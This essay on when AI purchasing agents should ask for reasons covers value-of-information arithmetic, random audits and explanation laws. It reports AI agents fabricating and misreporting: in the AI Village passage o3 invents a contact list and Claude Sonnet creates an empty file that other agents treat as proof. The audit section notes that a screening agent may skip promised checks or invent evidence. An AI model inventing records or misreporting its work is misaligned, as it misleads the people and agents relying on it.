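A loading plan is quick to check, but most reasons take more work. Under Premise 5, the purchasing agent weighs that work against the value of information, which depends on how likely an answer is to change its decision and how much the change would save.

### What an answer about the flagged supplier is worth

The flagged supplier had a 19% chance of being fraudulent (0.1927, to be more exact). Dropping an honest supplier costs $5,000 and keeping a fraudulent one costs $3,000. If the purchasing agent decides now, its expected losses are:

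keep: 0.1927 × $3,000 ≈ $578

drop: 0.8073 × $5,000 ≈ $4,037

The agent should keep the supplier. Reasons that always revealed whether the supplier was fraudulent would cut the expected loss from $578 to zero, so $578 is the most any answer can be worth. If the payment company charged $600 for its file, the agent could refuse without asking what was in it.

Real reasons are less conclusive. Suppose they look damning for 90% of flagged suppliers that are fraudulent and 10% of those that are honest.

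1. The chance that the supplier is fraudulent and the reasons look damning is 0.1927 × 0.9 ≈ 0.173.
2. The chance that it is honest and the reasons look damning is 0.8073 × 0.1 ≈ 0.081.
3. Damning reasons therefore raise the probability of fraud to 0.173/(0.173 + 0.081), or about 68%. This is above the 62.5% at which dropping the supplier becomes worthwhile, so the agent drops it. If the reasons look harmless, the probability falls to about 3% and the agent keeps it.
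4. The agent will still make some mistakes. Keeping fraudulent suppliers whose reasons look harmless costs $58 on average, and dropping honest ones whose reasons look damning costs $404.
5. The expected loss is now about $461 instead of $578, so the reasons are worth about $117.

If the reasons look damning for 80% of fraudulent suppliers and 20% of honest ones, damning reasons would raise the probability of fraud from 19% to 49%. The agent would still keep the supplier, so the reasons are worth nothing.

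| Reasons look damning for | Probability of fraud if damning | Best response if damning | Expected loss | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of fraudulent, 0% of honest | 100% | Drop | $0 | $578 |
| 90% of fraudulent, 10% of honest | 68% | Drop | $461 | $117 |
| 80% of fraudulent, 20% of honest | 49% | Keep | $578 | $0 |

The agent has to estimate these percentages, perhaps from earlier flags that somebody investigated. If it overestimated the quality of the reasons, believing it was in the second row when it was in the third, it would drop every supplier with damning reasons. Its expected loss would be $923, which is $345 more than if it had never asked.

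### Questions that are only worth asking together

Suppose the payment company has two records on the supplier, and each looks damning for 80% of fraudulent suppliers and 20% of honest ones. Either record alone is worth nothing. But if the two are independent once we know whether the supplier is honest, two damning records raise the probability of fraud to 79%, and the agent should drop the supplier. Fraudulent suppliers have two damning records 64% of the time and honest ones 4% of the time, so the pair is worth:

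0.1927 × 0.64 × $3,000 − 0.8073 × 0.04 × $5,000 ≈ $209

The first part is the fraud losses that the agent avoids, and the second is the cost of dropping honest suppliers by mistake.

An agent that valued each question separately would never ask the first one, so it should value a plan of questions instead. If each record costs $100, buying both at once leaves a gain of about $9. The first record looks damning 32% of the time, so buying the second only in that case lowers the average total cost from $200 to $132 and raises the gain to $77.

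### The cost of waiting

An answer is worth less if it arrives late. Suppose the $3,000 loss from a fraudulent supplier builds up evenly over 30 days, and the payment company takes six days to reply. By then only $2,400 is left to save, and the value of the better reasons falls from $117 to about $13.

The agent could hold the supplier's payments while it waits. If that stops the losses from building up and costs $10 a day when the supplier is honest, a six-day hold costs about $48 on average, and the reasons would still be worth $68. Waiting without a hold is nearly as bad as not asking, so the agent should decide whether to ask and whether to hold payments at the same time.

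### Mistakes that other agents copy

The purchasing agent's calculation covers only its own losses. If nine other buyers face the same costs and copy whatever it does, the better reasons would save the ten buyers about $1,166 in total. If those reasons cost $300, the purchasing agent is right by its own calculation not to ask for them, but the group misses a net gain of $866. This is Banerjee's herd externality, except that the first agent does too little research instead of hiding what it knows.

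The buyers could split the $300, or a marketplace could investigate once and charge each of them $30. The gain would be smaller if some buyers would have noticed the mistake themselves.

Reid and colleagues describe a mistake that spread in this way. In AI Village, a public experiment, AI agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025 one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, spending more than eight hours each, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. If the agents had asked o3 about the list, it might only have invented something else. It would have been better to ask for a record of who had created the file and from what.

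### Explanations take work on both sides

Getting reasons takes effort, in addition to the fee and delay already discussed. In *Modes of Communication*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2005) model the effort the sender puts into explaining and the receiver puts into understanding. Their example is a 30-page proof of a new theorem. Someone with one minute to look at it can only judge whether the mathematician seems competent and honest, so for that reader the proof is no better than a bare claim.

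In the model, the probability that the receiver understands is

p = x × y

where x is the sender's effort and y is the receiver's, both between 0 and 1. With efforts of 0.8 and 0.5, the receiver understands 40% of the time. If either makes no effort, nothing gets through. Each side gains more from trying when the other tries harder, so communication can break down completely when one side loses interest.

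Trust can also lead agents to stop giving reasons. Suppose a sourcing agent earns a commission whenever a purchasing agent accepts a supplier it recommends. A good supplier earns the purchasing agent $1,000 and a bad one loses it $1,000, and the sourcing agent can't tell whether the supplier it is recommending is good or bad. The purchasing agent should accept an unexplained recommendation if the supplier is more than 50% likely to be good.

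| Chance that the supplier is good | What happens | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | The sourcing agent must explain, and 40% of explanations get through | $196, less the effort of reading |
| 51% | The buyer accepts without an explanation | $20 |
| 60% | The buyer accepts without an explanation | $200 |

At 51% reliability, the sourcing agent stops explaining because its commission is safe and the details could only put the buyer off. This leaves the buyer worse off than with a slightly less reliable agent that still explains. Only a considerably more reliable agent would make up for the lost explanations.

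If the sourcing agent does know which suppliers are good, the buyer may be able to prevent this by treating a missing explanation as a bad sign. Dewatripont and Tirole found that this can work for a range of trust just above the threshold. But the sourcing agent also has no reason to explain if it expects the buyer to accept anyway, so the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other.

They distinguish the content of a message from cues, which are information about the sender's credibility, such as its record or an endorsement. A sender's reputation score is a cue. When cues are cheap, their effect on explanations depends on what they reveal:

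- A bad cue reduces the effort that both sides put into content, because the buyer is less likely to act on it.
- A moderately good cue increases that effort, because an explanation now has a better chance of leading to a deal.
- A very good cue ends it, because the buyer accepts without reading.

A buyer can rely on cues alone only when its job is to approve or reject something. A maintenance agent that has to fit a new seal needs to understand the instructions, even if it trusts whoever wrote them.

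The model is consistent with psychology experiments in which people read arguments more carefully when the issue affected them personally, and less carefully when they were one of several evaluators. Five agents that each review the same file might therefore check it less thoroughly than one agent with sole responsibility, though AI agents may not reduce their effort the way people do.

AI agents can also read and write with far less effort than people, which should favour content over cues. However, checking a bank record still takes work outside the conversation, and a sender can more easily overwhelm a receiver with text. Dewatripont and Tirole mention managers who distract a board of directors with a huge amount of mostly minor information. The risk of such distraction is another reason to ask for specific records.

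### Checking a few cases at random

A buyer that usually accepts flags without reasons can still give the sender a motive to have good reasons by asking for the evidence behind a few flags chosen at random.

Suppose the screening agent's operator saves $50 by issuing a flag without doing the promised checks, and loses $1,000 in refunds and future business if the buyer finds out. If the buyer asks for evidence in a share q of cases, the operator's average gain from cheating is

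$50 − q × $1,000

which is negative when q is above 5%. If each check costs the buyer $20, checking 6% of flags costs an average of $1.20 per flag, compared with $20 for checking them all.

More generally, the share of cases to check must exceed

gain from cheating / (penalty × chance that a check reveals it)

| Gain from cheating | Penalty | Chance that a check reveals it | Share of cases to check |
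|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $1,000 | 100% | More than 5% |
| $50 | $1,000 | 50% | More than 10% |
| $50 | $200 | 100% | More than 25% |
| $2,000 | $1,000 | 100% | No share is enough |

In the last row, cheating is profitable even if the buyer checks every case. A single checking rate for all orders would therefore leave the largest ones unprotected, so the buyer should check more often or demand a larger bond as the stakes rise.

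The calculation holds only if whoever controls the sender cares about the money, knows that checks happen and can't avoid the penalty by registering under a new name. The sender also must not be able to predict which cases the buyer will check, so the buyer should ask for reasons only after receiving the flag. Even then, a language model could invent evidence when asked. The buyer can make this harder by requiring the sender to store a dated, tamper-evident copy of its evidence with each flag.

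Random checks do little about honest mistakes. If the screening agent is bad at its job, the threat of a penalty won't improve it unless its operator fixes it in response, and checking 6% of its results will miss 94% of its errors. The threat also won't deter an attacker who has taken over the agent and won't bear the penalty.

If checks deter all cheating, the earlier calculation gives them zero value of information, because each one finds nothing and leaves the buyer's decision unchanged. A purchasing agent that judged every request by that standard would stop checking, and cheating would become profitable again. Its operator should set the rate of checks in advance and not let the agent skip those that look pointless.

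### When the law requires reasons

These calculations cover only what reasons are worth to the agent making the decision. A person the decision is about may need them far more. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in court documents as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had found CK's finances too weak. With so little revenue at stake, the operator had almost no incentive to ask how the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had reached its result. Without the reasons, CK did not know what to dispute.

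Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions that significantly affect a person and rest solely on automated processing. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The regulation also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

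An earlier case tested whether these rules apply to a company that only supplies a score. After a lender refused an applicant a loan, the German credit agency SCHUFA told the applicant the score and roughly how it was calculated. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and argued that its customers made the actual decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected that argument and ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

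The judges were concerned about a gap that compressed signals create. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally doesn't have the information. Under the ruling, the sender's duties depend on what the receiver does. The more a lender defers to a score, the more likely the score is to count as a decision, though the judgment sets no exact threshold.

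CK's case then settled what an explanation must contain. Dun & Bradstreet had said it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it provided suggested that CK was creditworthy. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted it to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor and a list of other scores for comparison.

The CJEU's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) requires the company to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to a person's data, in a concise form that the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. It may be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. A formula might be more useful to a purchasing agent, which could run it on its own data, but a person contesting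 a refusal needs to know which facts mattered.

Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrecy. The judges held that a company may not refuse on this ground alone. It must show the protected information to a regulator or court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. AI agents could use a similar arrangement, in which an independent examiner inspects the screening agent's evidence and reports whether it supports the flag.

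Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its reasons or explain how to get them. FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* describes a ruling by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that lenders have this duty even when another company supplies the model. A lender's agent that refuses applicants based only on a score therefore needs reasons it can pass on, even if they would never change its decision.

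These duties can also improve decisions. An applicant may immediately recognize that an unpaid bill belongs to somebody else, which the lender and the credit agency could not easily discover. But the rights described here protect people who apply for credit or have data held about them, so they would not generally help the pump company get an explanation of its fraud flag.

### Changes to these duties in 2026

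The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to the digital rights network EDRi (2026), the proposal would have moved Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise between member states dropped this change. The package was still before the Council and the European Parliament in mid-July, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026).

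In the US, the CFPB changed its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, none of which removes the duty to state reasons. One ends the "effects test", which allowed challenges to lending criteria that disadvantaged a protected group even if the lender didn't intend it. Applicants can still find out why a lender refused them, but a reason that looks neutral may now be harder to challenge. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* argues that the rule severely damages fair lending enforcement.

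Steptoe's *CFPB Substantially Scales Back Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule* reports that, under a separate rule, the CFPB removed denial reasons from the data it will collect on small-business loans. This makes patterns in denials harder to see. If a faulty score led many lenders to refuse sound businesses, each business might learn its own reason without anyone seeing how often that reason came up.

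### Agents from different organisations

Laws like these cover only some decisions. For the rest, organisations whose agents deal with one another have to agree on what evidence to keep and when to share it. The August 2026 report by Reid and colleagues for the Australian government sets out ways to do this. It suggests some controls that organisations can apply alone and others that need shared rules or infrastructure, but it makes no policy recommendations.

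Some of the controls help agents notice that they need to ask. In one example, an employee's assistant sends a booking agent a plain-text request for a trip to Sydney. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. If the request had been a form with fields for the departure airport and class of travel, the booking agent would have seen the empty fields and asked about them.

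Forms don't help if the two sides read them differently. In another example, a buyer's agent orders 18 units of coffee for delivery on 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier reads 18 crates on 3 July. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations agree on what each field means and have both agents restate the terms before they commit to a deal.

Other controls preserve evidence. Each organisation would sign the records of its own agents' actions, and a shared log would reveal any later alteration. Signing stops an organisation from changing its account afterwards, which would make random checks more effective, although it doesn't prove that a record is true. Agents could also prove a specific claim without revealing the information behind it. For example, a buyer could show that it had enough money for an order without disclosing its bank balance.

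Reid and colleagues also recommend leaving time for questions. They suggest delays similar to trading pauses in fast-moving markets, human approval for large or irreversible deals, and a clearance period before a deal becomes final. They describe a company that authorises its agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. It could have avoided this by checking the limit again, without knowing the reasons for it.

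No organisation can fully test a system that includes other companies' agents, so the report suggests joint tests in a shared environment. An organisation without access to one could simulate suppliers and buyers, but these may behave differently from the real ones.

Much of this isn't available yet when agents deal with unknown agents on the open internet. Reid and colleagues found no widely trusted body that issues identities to AI agents. They also found no reputation system in use that both resists fake identities and corrects for language models' tendency to give praise more weight than criticism. They advise treating every unknown agent as potentially hostile, however cooperative it seems, and limiting the losses it can cause the organisation.

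Such a limit also reduces the need for reasons. If the purchasing agent could lose at most $200 to the flagged supplier instead of $3,000, keeping the supplier would cost it $39 on average, so even perfect reasons would be worth at most $39.
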